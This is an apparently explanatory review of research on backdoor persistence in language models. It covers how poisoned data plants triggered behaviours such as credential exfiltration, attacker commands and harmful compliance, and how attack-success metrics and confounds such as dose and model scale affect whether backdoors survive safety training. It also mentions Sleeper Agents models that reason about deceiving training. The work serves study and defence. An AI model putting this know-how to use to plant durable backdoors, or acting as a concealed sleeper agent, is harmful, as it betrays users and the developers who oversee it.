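# Insertion dose, training intensity and model scale as confounds in backdoor persistence studies

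## What a backdoor persistence experiment does

A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters or a circumstance, such as the language a user writes in or the year a prompt mentions. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In a backdoor persistence study, researchers deliberately plant such a behaviour, then train the model with the sort of methods developers use to make models helpful and harmless, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

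One reason to run these experiments is computer security. Many developers start from model weights that somebody else produced. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, study an attacker who releases a backdoored model that unsuspecting developers then train further. An attacker can also work through the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) surveys earlier attacks at three stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, then fine-tuning on example answers, then training on human feedback. The attacker adds poisoned examples that teach the model to link the trigger to the unwanted behaviour, and needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

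The other reason comes from AI safety research. A model might learn to behave well in training so that it can pursue some other aim once people deploy it. In August 2023, when nobody had a natural example to study, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* to build some. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted property so that they can study it. The proposal also explains why persistence is worth testing. If ordinary safety training removed the bad behaviour from every model built to misbehave after deployment, that would be evidence that such failures are unlikely in practice. The researchers did not expect this outcome and mentioned preliminary results against it.

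### Planting the backdoor

Insertion usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives inputs paired with the answers it should give, and each update shifts its weights so that those answers become more probable. To plant a backdoor, researchers mix in poisoned pairs. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) the objective is

$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

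where θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the answer to it. The set D_clean holds ordinary examples, and D_poison holds triggered inputs with the attacker's answers. The formula leaves open how many examples D_poison contains, and how long and how hard the minimisation runs. Researchers choose both, and they choose differently.

To check that insertion has worked, they compute the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. A second number, the false triggering rate (FTR), is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the same behaviour appears:

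$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trigger}), \qquad \text{FTR} = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no trigger})$$

A successful insertion brings the first close to 100% and the second close to zero. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, reached about 100% and 0% with every combination of trigger and response they validated in an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues studied software-engineering agents, which are models that edit and run code by themselves. Their backdoor makes the agent send credentials to an outsider. They used 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same working context, but one includes the trigger and the malicious command, while the other has no trigger and continues with the normal next step. ASR after insertion was 100% at all three model sizes they tried.

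ASR depends on the test as well as the model. After further clean training, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 20% when the trigger was placed at random in the agent's working history, as it had been during insertion, but 2% when the trigger was in the first eligible place. Two studies may therefore report different ASRs just because their tests differ.

Insertion can also change more than the response to the trigger. In that study, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, while the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a backdoor stay covert, and it means the second phase started from a damaged model.

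### Safety training and the second measurement

In the second phase, researchers train the backdoored model on clean data and then measure ASR again. The clean data do not contain the trigger, because the experiment imitates a developer who does not know the trigger exists. Ordinary safety training therefore does not correct the backdoor directly. If the backdoor fades, that is a side effect of weight changes made for another purpose.

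These experiments use three families of training. SFT works as it did during insertion, except that all the answers are good. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method of this kind, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

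In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an update algorithm that limits how far a single step can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Developers often pair GRPO with a score that a program can compute, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

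Zhan and colleagues applied SFT and then GRPO to improve skill in software work rather than harmlessness. Their training serves the same purpose in the experiment as harmlessness training would, because the data is clean and contains no trigger, and the developer does not suspect a backdoor.

| Model size (Zhan and colleagues) | ASR after insertion | ASR after SFT | ASR after SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
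| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) removed almost none of what remained. A plausible reason is that SFT trains the model, token by token, to reproduce text it didn't write, whereas reinforcement learning reweights the model's own outputs, so a backdoor that never fires during training is never penalised. But the comparison is uneven, because SFT ran for 3,000 updates, while GRPO ran for 150 steps and started from a model that SFT had already changed.

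Each figure also comes from 100 triggered prompts, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a change from 7% to 8% is a difference of one response. ASR rose and fell during SFT, so the result also depends on when training stops.

The second ASR measurement needs a check on general ability, because training that ruins a model will also bring its ASR to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 4.3% after insertion to 6.7% after SFT and 9.0% after GRPO, so its backdoor did not fade merely because the model lost general ability.

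Researchers disagree on what counts as survival. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with a model that was never trained on the poison. A backdoor that has lost most of its force can therefore still count as persistent. In Huang and colleagues' finer classification, a backdoor may persist, survive in part or disappear, or its trigger may come to set off a different behaviour that later training installed. Huang and colleagues also trained models to recognise a known trigger and decline to act on it. The harmful action nearly vanished while recognition stayed at 100%, so a low ASR does not establish that a model no longer recognises its trigger.

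### The claims of Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this type is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built model organisms with two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave another. Models with the second kind repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise answered like a normal assistant.

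Hubinger and colleagues then applied SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. Their central claim is that the backdoors survived all three. For the code backdoor, the reinforcement learning was PPO with scores from a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more frequent afterwards. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's group considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations. Another concern is that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly instead of removing the behaviour.

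The paper also claims that backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to produce chain-of-thought reasoning about deceiving the training process. The reasoning models kept their advantage under chain-of-thought distillation, in which researchers generate answers with written reasoning, delete the reasoning, and train the model on the answers alone.

Other researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), sleeper agents are especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations while keeping their harmful capabilities. Matsuoka (2026) claims less in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He credits this line of work with showing that conditional behaviour can survive some later tuning, but does not treat a model that researchers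 poisoned in the laboratory as evidence that any vendor has released a poisoned one. Zhang and colleagues say that if an attacker succeeds in poisoning a model during fine-tuning, later safety training on clean data may fail to overwrite the backdoor. They doubt that real attackers would have the access to fine-tuning that this assumes.

The conditional reading is the safest of these, and it makes the conclusion depend on the "if". A backdoor can be weakly or firmly established in a model, and Hubinger and colleagues were free to establish theirs firmly.

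Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. *three types of model organism*, a LessWrong post, classes sleeper agents as "worst-case" organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible in order to stress-test a safety method. A method that defeats the worst case should also defeat milder ones. One commenter objected that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never prove its absence. A more important limit here is that the worst-case argument supports a conclusion only when the safety method works, and in *Sleeper Agents* the methods failed. Their failure against a very firmly planted backdoor doesn't show how they would fare against a weaker one.

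### Confounds

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result. Suppose a school tries a new textbook in its morning classes and keeps the old one in the afternoon. If the morning pupils do better, the reason may be the book or the time of day.

Comparisons between backdoor studies are often confounded. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor during pre-training that was meant to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. After SFT and DPO, they found no consistent sign that it worked, and they contrasted this result with *Sleeper Agents*. But the two experiments differ in the training stage at which the backdoor was planted, the amount of malicious data, the intended behaviour, the models and the safety training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had at most 7 billion parameters and a short pre-training run, were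 not capable enough to learn the pattern. They also had no numerical success rate for this backdoor from before safety training, so we can't tell whether the models never learned it or safety training removed it. A simpler backdoor in the same study, which made the model produce gibberish, survived safety training.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have the same problem. Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*. A group that later rebuilt the experiment on Llama models pointed out that these attempts had used both smaller models and fewer training samples, and either difference could explain the failures. Anthropic's 2023 proposal had called for a "phase diagram" showing how each feature of the training setup affects the outcome, with the number of times training rewarded the wrong behaviour as one axis.

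Four features of the insertion phase are the main candidates:

- the number of poisoned examples, or more generally the dose, which studies give as unique examples, as tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) or as a share of the training data;
- training intensity, which covers the number of passes over the data, the number and size of the updates, the optimizer that computes them, and whether they reach all of the model's weights or only a small added set;
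- chain-of-thought distillation, present or absent;
- model size, counted in parameters.

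## Why near-perfect success before safety training hides differences in strength

Any of these four features could make a backdoor stronger without changing the result of the usual check, which is whether ASR is near 100% after insertion. ASR cannot pass 100%, but the model's preference for the backdoor behaviour can keep growing, so backdoors of different strengths can all score near 100%. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) states that ASR "reflects the strength of the implanted backdoor", which is fair in the middle of the range but not near the top.

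### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose that ASR depends on a single quantity m, the margin in favour of the backdoor behaviour:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}$$

The margin m is the natural logarithm of the odds that a triggered prompt produces the backdoor behaviour. At m = 0 the odds are even and ASR is 50%. Each one-unit increase in m multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

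Model A has a margin of 5 and model B a margin of 10. Their ASRs are 99.3% and 99.995%, a difference of about 2 prompts in 300. On a test of 100 prompts, model A would get a perfect score about half the time. If the same safety training lowers both margins by 7, model A falls to −2, an ASR of about 12%, and model B falls to 3, an ASR of about 95%. Anyone who looked only at the ASRs would conclude that safety training worked on A and failed on B, although it lowered both margins by the same amount.

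Testing on more prompts helps only a little. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which concerns models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, a backdoor fired on all 200 test prompts. The 95% confidence interval is 98.2% to 100%, so by the formula the margin could be about 4 or anything higher. The method of generating answers can hide even more. Zhan and colleagues had the model take the most probable token at every step, so a slight preference for each token of the malicious command counts as a full success.

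The same arithmetic applies to model size. Suppose a small network and a large one are trained on the same poisoned examples for the same number of steps, and the large network learns a larger margin because it learns more from each example. After identical safety training, the large network keeps its backdoor and the small one mostly loses it. This could explain why *Sleeper Agents* reports greater persistence in its largest models, and initial ASRs near 100% cannot rule it out. Whether the cause is the margin or model size itself matters for judging whether safety training becomes less effective as models grow. If the margin is the whole explanation, a small model with more insertion training would keep its backdoor just as well. The distinction may not matter to a developer worried about one particular poisoned dataset, because the larger model is more dangerous either way.

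### Measuring strength below the surface

A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can measure the margin without waiting for failures. Most persistence results rest on counts of successes. Zhan and colleagues also measured the backdoor loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the malicious command after a triggered input. They defined strength as

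$$S = -\log(L_{\text{bd}} + \epsilon)$$

where L_bd is the loss and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When p is close to 1, the loss is close to 1 − p, and S is then nearly the same number as m. (This holds if the loss covers the whole command. An average over its tokens would give a higher S.) Their 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9 after insertion. Read as a margin, that means about one failure in 54,000 triggered prompts, far too few for a test of 100 prompts to detect.

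They then made variants of the backdoored model that differed in strength and gave all of them the same clean SFT. Afterwards, the weakest variants had an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. In a separate comparison, similar to the worked example, a version with a strength of 5.5 had an ASR of 5% after SFT, and one with a strength of 14.3 had an ASR of 74%. By the formula, both would have fired on more than 99% of triggered prompts before SFT.

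These results are good evidence that differences in strength hidden by near-perfect success before safety training affect persistence, but the percentages may not hold in other settings. The sweep over many variants used an earlier data split, in which some training sets overlapped. With that split, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40% after SFT, compared with 20% with strictly separated data.

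### Where the margin model is too simple

In the worked example, safety training subtracts 7 from every margin. A standard approximation shows when that would be true. If θ stands for the weights, G for the gradient of the clean training loss and η for the learning rate, one update changes the margin by roughly

$$m(\theta - \eta G) - m(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla m(\theta) \cdot G$$

The product on the right measures how far the clean update moves against the direction that strengthens the backdoor. Two backdoors lose the same amount only if this product is the same for both throughout training, which there is no general reason to expect.

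Zhan and colleagues measured a closely related quantity, which they call gradient compatibility. Clean training at first reinforces the backdoor if this value is positive and erodes it if the value is negative. Their three models all had an initial ASR of 100%, but their gradient compatibility differed in both sign and size.

| Model size (Zhan and colleagues) | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT |
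|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The largest model was neither the weakest nor the strongest, so strength did not rise steadily with size. The order of the final ASRs follows compatibility rather than strength, but this is only suggestive, because there are just three models and two are almost level. A clearer example is a version with a strength of 11.7 that lost its backdoor completely within the first pass over the clean data. It had a compatibility of −0.508 and produced the malicious command on 87% of inputs without the trigger. Clean training penalises that mistake directly, so the large margin gave little protection.

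Training also removes the backdoor unevenly over time. Taken at face value, the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model imply that 3,000 updates cut its margin by about 12, from 10.9 to −1.4. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%, a further cut of about 0.2 in the margin. After the researchers switched to fresh data, ASR fell to 2% in 3,100 updates, while a branch that stayed on the old data remained at 16% for the 800 updates they evaluated. The fresh data came from failed attempts at software tasks, so something other than its novelty may have caused the drop.

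Part of the slowdown may occur because ASR averages over prompts with different margins. An ASR of 20% could mean that every prompt has a one-in-five chance of triggering the backdoor, or that a fifth of the prompts nearly always trigger it and the rest never do. In the second case, ASR would hardly change until the margins on those prompts were nearly gone.

A more basic difficulty is that persistence may not be a single quantity. If safety training reduced every margin by the same amount at each step, the backdoor that started stronger would stay ahead throughout. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, three backdoors that all started near 100% ASR decayed at different speeds under clean training, and one that dropped faster than another at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. The researchers remark that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional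 property", but with only three cases they decline to say what governs it. The margin model is still useful for showing that equal initial ASRs do not establish equal strength, but it is a poor tool for predicting how much of a given backdoor will survive.

### Measures of persistence

Studies also differ in the final measure they report. The table applies four common ones to models A and B, assuming that safety training lowers each margin by 7 over 1,000 steps at an even rate and can continue beyond that.

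| Measure (illustrative) | Model A, margin 5 | Model B, margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final ASR, after 1,000 steps | 12% | 95% |
| Final ASR divided by initial ASR | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Steps until ASR falls below 50% | about 710 | about 1,430 |
| Success in any of 32 independent attempts, after 1,000 steps | 98% | nearly 100% |

Someone about to deploy the model would naturally measure its final attack success rate (ASR). But final ASR depends on both how strongly the attacker planted the backdoor and how much of it safety training removed, and these can't be separated using final ASR alone.

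Dividing by the initial ASR is meant to correct for the starting point, but it barely does so near the ceiling, because dividing by 0.993 or 0.99995 leaves the number almost unchanged. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the drop in a backdoor's effectiveness after a defence, which has the same weakness when both starting scores are near-perfect. Below the ceiling, the correction makes a difference. *AdvBDGen* (2024) planted a backdoor at four doses and compared ASR without safety training and after three epochs of it, where an epoch is one pass over the data. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

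| Poisoned share of data (*AdvBDGen*) | ASR without safety training | ASR after safety training | Ratio | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 46% | 35% | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 4% | 49% | 35% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 57% | 47% | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Measured by final ASR, the largest dose produced a backdoor more than twice as persistent as the smallest. The ratio and the fall in margin show no clear trend with dose, which suggests that safety training weakened the backdoor by roughly the same amount each time. Both descriptions are correct, so a study that reports only one is incomplete.

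In the illustrative table, steps until removal is the only measure proportional to the hidden difference, since model B has twice the margin and takes twice as long. But the count means little without the learning rate. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which rebuilt the Sleeper Agents experiment on Llama models, cutting the learning rate to a third made removal take more than ten times as many steps. Some backdoors in that study also vanished and later returned, so a backdoor may not be permanently removed when ASR first reaches zero.

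The last measure counts a prompt as a success if the backdoor fires in any of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%, over 32 attempts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, use 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and users, and an attacker needs only one success. They poisoned pre-training data, turned the resulting models into command-line agents with clean training, and reported both versions of the measure. These are their results for a trigger made of ordinary text:

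| Model size (Hu and colleagues) | ASR per attempt | ASR in any of 32 attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.9% | 51.9% | 97.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |

The largest model's success rate is about 73 times the smallest's by one measure and 7 times by the other. The expected figures in the last column are too high partly because each row averages three training runs with very different rates. But the gap between expected and observed rates also appears within single runs. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the best run reached 25.7% per attempt, which would give almost 100% over 32 independent attempts, yet no run exceeded 83.5%. Some prompts evidently set off the backdoor often and others hardly ever, and an average ASR hides this variation.

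Hu and colleagues' experiment also shows how the ratio can break down. Before SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 30.2% over 32 attempts, because it had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. After all the clean training, its ASR was 92.7%. The ratio is therefore about 3, which cannot be the share of the backdoor that survived.

### Controlling for insertion strength

The most direct control is to match models on margin before safety training begins. Researchers would measure the loss on triggered outputs at intervals during insertion and take each model when it reaches an agreed value. Large and small networks would then start the comparison with equal strength rather than equal numbers of training steps. However, the small network would probably need more training to reach that value, and the extra training could affect persistence in some other way. Matching is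 also harder for insecure code than for a fixed command. Researchers can compute the probability of the command's one correct wording, but insecure code can take countless forms, and the probability of any single form is a poor guide to their total probability.

Researchers can avoid measuring the margin by varying the dose. They plant the same backdoor at several doses, give every model identical safety training, and plot final ASR against dose to find how large a dose each kind of model needs to keep, say, half its ASR. If the large network's curve has the same shape but reaches that level at a lower dose, the simplest explanation is that it learns more from each example. Some doses should be small enough, as all four were in *AdvBDGen*, to leave the initial ASR below 100%, because it gives information about strength only when it is below 100%. Researchers can also vary the amount of insertion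 training, as the Llama replication did by starting safety training from six checkpoints saved during insertion, the earliest after 100 steps.

Reporting several removal budgets guards against an unlucky choice of safety training. If training lowers the margins of models A and B by 1 instead of 7, both still have an ASR above 98%. If it lowers them by 15, both end below 1%. Only a budget between these extremes reveals that the two models differ. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* shows how abruptly ASR can change, using one backdoored model fine-tuned on clean data for 25 epochs under nine settings. In all six runs at the two lower learning rates, ASR stayed at 99% or 100%. At the highest rate, it ended at 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was at least 99% in every run, so general damage to the model does not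 explain the drops in ASR. Testing only one of the lower learning rates would have suggested that clean training barely affects the backdoor, while testing only the highest rate with the strongest weight decay would have suggested that it removes the backdoor entirely.

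## How many poisoned examples were used

The experiments in this section used from a few dozen poisoned examples to about 500,000 poisoned documents. Two thresholds lie somewhere in that range. The first is the dose at which the model shows the backdoor behaviour when insertion ends, and the second is the dose at which some of that behaviour remains after safety training. Researchers have measured the first far more carefully than the second, which could be high even if the first is low.

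### The dose at which a backdoor works

The largest set of measurements comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions published in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

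The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

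The result is surprising because the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the share of poisoned data decided the outcome, the largest model should have needed thousands of poisoned documents.

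Model size is a confound in the main comparison because it grew together with the amount of clean data. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could cancel the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which varied the clean data while model size stayed fixed. The number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome, but this check covers only a fourfold range of clean data, compared with more than twentyfold in the main comparison.

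They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. For this test they continued training an existing model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASRs, whatever the share. But the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were put into one batch, the group of examples behind a single update. The researchers suspect that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. When batches were made up entirely of poisoned examples, a high ASR took about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of spreading the poisoned examples, and the number can be much higher in other cases.

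Fewer poisoned examples were enough in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed ordinary instructions with two equal sets of harmful requests. One set included the trigger and was paired with harmful answers, and the other lacked the trigger and was paired with refusals. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. One model they examined closely was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and complied with 96% of triggered requests.

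They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also gave that model the German backdoor. For the German version, ASR passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted an equation to these results:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. Solving for β gives the dose needed to reach a chosen ASR:

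$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

Dataset size appears in the equation only inside a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required dose by about five poisoned examples, whatever the target ASR. The equation is a rough summary. It predicts an ASR of 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the runs needed more, and the researchers warn that other equations could fit the data just as well.

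### Why survival may take a much larger dose

All of these figures concern the first threshold. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would persist through realistic safety training. The margin from the previous section (the log-odds of the backdoor behaviour) is a reason to expect the two thresholds to be far apart.

During SFT, the push that a poisoned example gives to the margin is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the backdoor answer. The example changes the model a great deal while the model still gets it wrong, and hardly at all once the model gets it right. Let N be the number of poisoned examples and c the largest push that one example can give. Then

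$$\frac{dm}{dN} = \frac{c}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m + e^{m} = cN + \text{constant}$$

While m is well below zero, the margin rises by nearly c with each example, and ASR climbs from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of doses. Once m is well above zero, it grows only logarithmically with N, so doubling the dose adds about 0.7 to the margin.

The table shows this calculation for a model that starts at a margin of −10, with c equal to 0.1. As in the earlier example, safety training lowers every margin by 7. The numbers are invented for illustration.

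| Poisoned examples (illustrative) | Margin after insertion | ASR after insertion | ASR after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.6 | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 93% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 99% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 90% |

An ASR of 50% takes about 110 examples before safety training and about 11,000 after it. Real training differs from this sketch. Common optimizers enlarge small gradients, so the margin may keep growing faster than it does in the equation, and a hundred near-copies of one example have less effect than a hundred varied ones. Safety training also might not subtract the same amount from every margin. The sketch is useful mainly for showing how a backdoor could take few examples to plant but many more to survive safety training.

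### Which doses survived

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pre-training data survives SFT and DPO. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of that text, or 100 million tokens. They tried four attacks in separate models. The first made the model produce gibberish, the second made it repeat private text from its prompt, and the third was the jailbreak described earlier. The fourth made the model state a false claim or favor one product over another. This attack was not a backdoor because it had no trigger, so any user might encounter its effects.

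Every attack except the jailbreak had a measurable effect after safety training. In the gibberish attack, up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish.

The jailbreak had the same dose as the others, so the dose needed for survival must depend on the behaviour. The data may be another reason for the difference, besides the models' limited ability. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests for the poison from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about AI answers, and used the preferred answers from the same collection in safety training. The clean data therefore taught the model how to respond to the kind of request the jailbreak involved, but included nothing that dealt as directly with gibberish.

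Zhang and colleagues also lowered the dose in tenfold steps, but only for the gibberish backdoor. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and at 0.001% the effect was still clear after safety training. They do not claim success for 0.0001%, the lowest dose they tried.

Zhang and colleagues and the later study's team both planted gibberish during pre-training, but how their thresholds compare depends heavily on the unit. Zhang and colleagues' 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 tokens, in 250 documents, that were enough for the backdoor to work in the later study. But Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were short, with a reply of just 256 bytes, so a million tokens must have filled more than 3,000 of them, over ten times the later study's count. Nobody has established which unit is right. The answer may depend on whether a model learns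 more from one long stretch of gibberish or from several short ones.

Backdoors from fine-tuning have fared worse, and their doses were much smaller. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests and almost none of the untriggered ones. This dose is in line with the 50 to 100 examples in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

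Clean safety training then drove ASR to near zero. The evidence is more direct for PPO, because those runs started from the 2% backdoor. The main DPO runs started from a weaker backdoor, with 0.5% of the refusals poisoned (about 22 examples). But Sanderson and colleagues also tried larger doses on the smallest model, and clean DPO removed the behaviour completely at every dose up to 4%. The 4% dose was 180 examples, twice as many as it took to reach an ASR above 90%. This result is unsurprising, because doubling the dose would add only 0.7 to the margin in the sketch above.

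Sanderson and colleagues believe that safety training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. They point to runs in which an attacker also poisons the preference data. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an ASR of 100%, while poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. But in those runs, poisoned DPO replaced clean DPO instead of following it. The results therefore show that an existing backdoor makes later poisoning more effective, but not that a backdoor lies dormant after clean training.

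More direct evidence comes from a three-stage experiment in the same study. The researchers planted the backdoor in SFT, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, the model that scores answers. The backdoor did not return, although this kind of reward poisoning had brought it out in the larger models when there was no clean DPO step. Clean DPO seems to have removed most of what the poisoned examples had taught, at least at these doses.

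Two other sets of experiments support the same conclusion. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions, ASR fell to nearly zero by 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also trained two GPT-3.5 models with the German backdoor, one with 90 poisoned examples and one with 180, to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought ASR below 30%. This is a harsh test because ordinary safety data would not address the behaviour so directly.

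In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), ordinary backdoors in two small models also faded under clean fine-tuning. ASR fell to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and below 5% in a one-billion-parameter model. A method that alters the model's weights directly, without poisoned data, kept an ASR of about 50% in the same comparison.

The two studies differed in dose and in most of the behaviours they tested, so their results don't show that backdoors last when planted in pre-training but not in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a million or more poisoned tokens, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most a couple of hundred examples. The one behaviour that both groups tried, compliance with harmful requests, disappeared in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment and never measurably appeared in Zhang and colleagues'.

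### A dose sweep through a full training pipeline

The study by Hu and colleagues comes closest to measuring the second threshold for a complex behaviour. Their backdoor makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and the attacker can poison only the pre-training text. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then applied SFT on about 144,000 examples for five epochs, DPO on about 9,400 preference pairs, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

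They generated the poisoned documents with another language model. To keep the documents varied, they divided each of 20 technical fields into 500 topics and had the model write about every topic in many styles, such as a forum answer or a manual page. The link between trigger and command stayed the same throughout. They tested two kinds of trigger, a rare string absent from ordinary text and a piece of ordinary text that a user might supply in a normal request.

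The dose sweep used the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. ASR was again measured over 32 attempts per prompt. The document count in the first row is calculated from the average document length at the other two doses.

| Poisoned share of the text | Documents | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | ASR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
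| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

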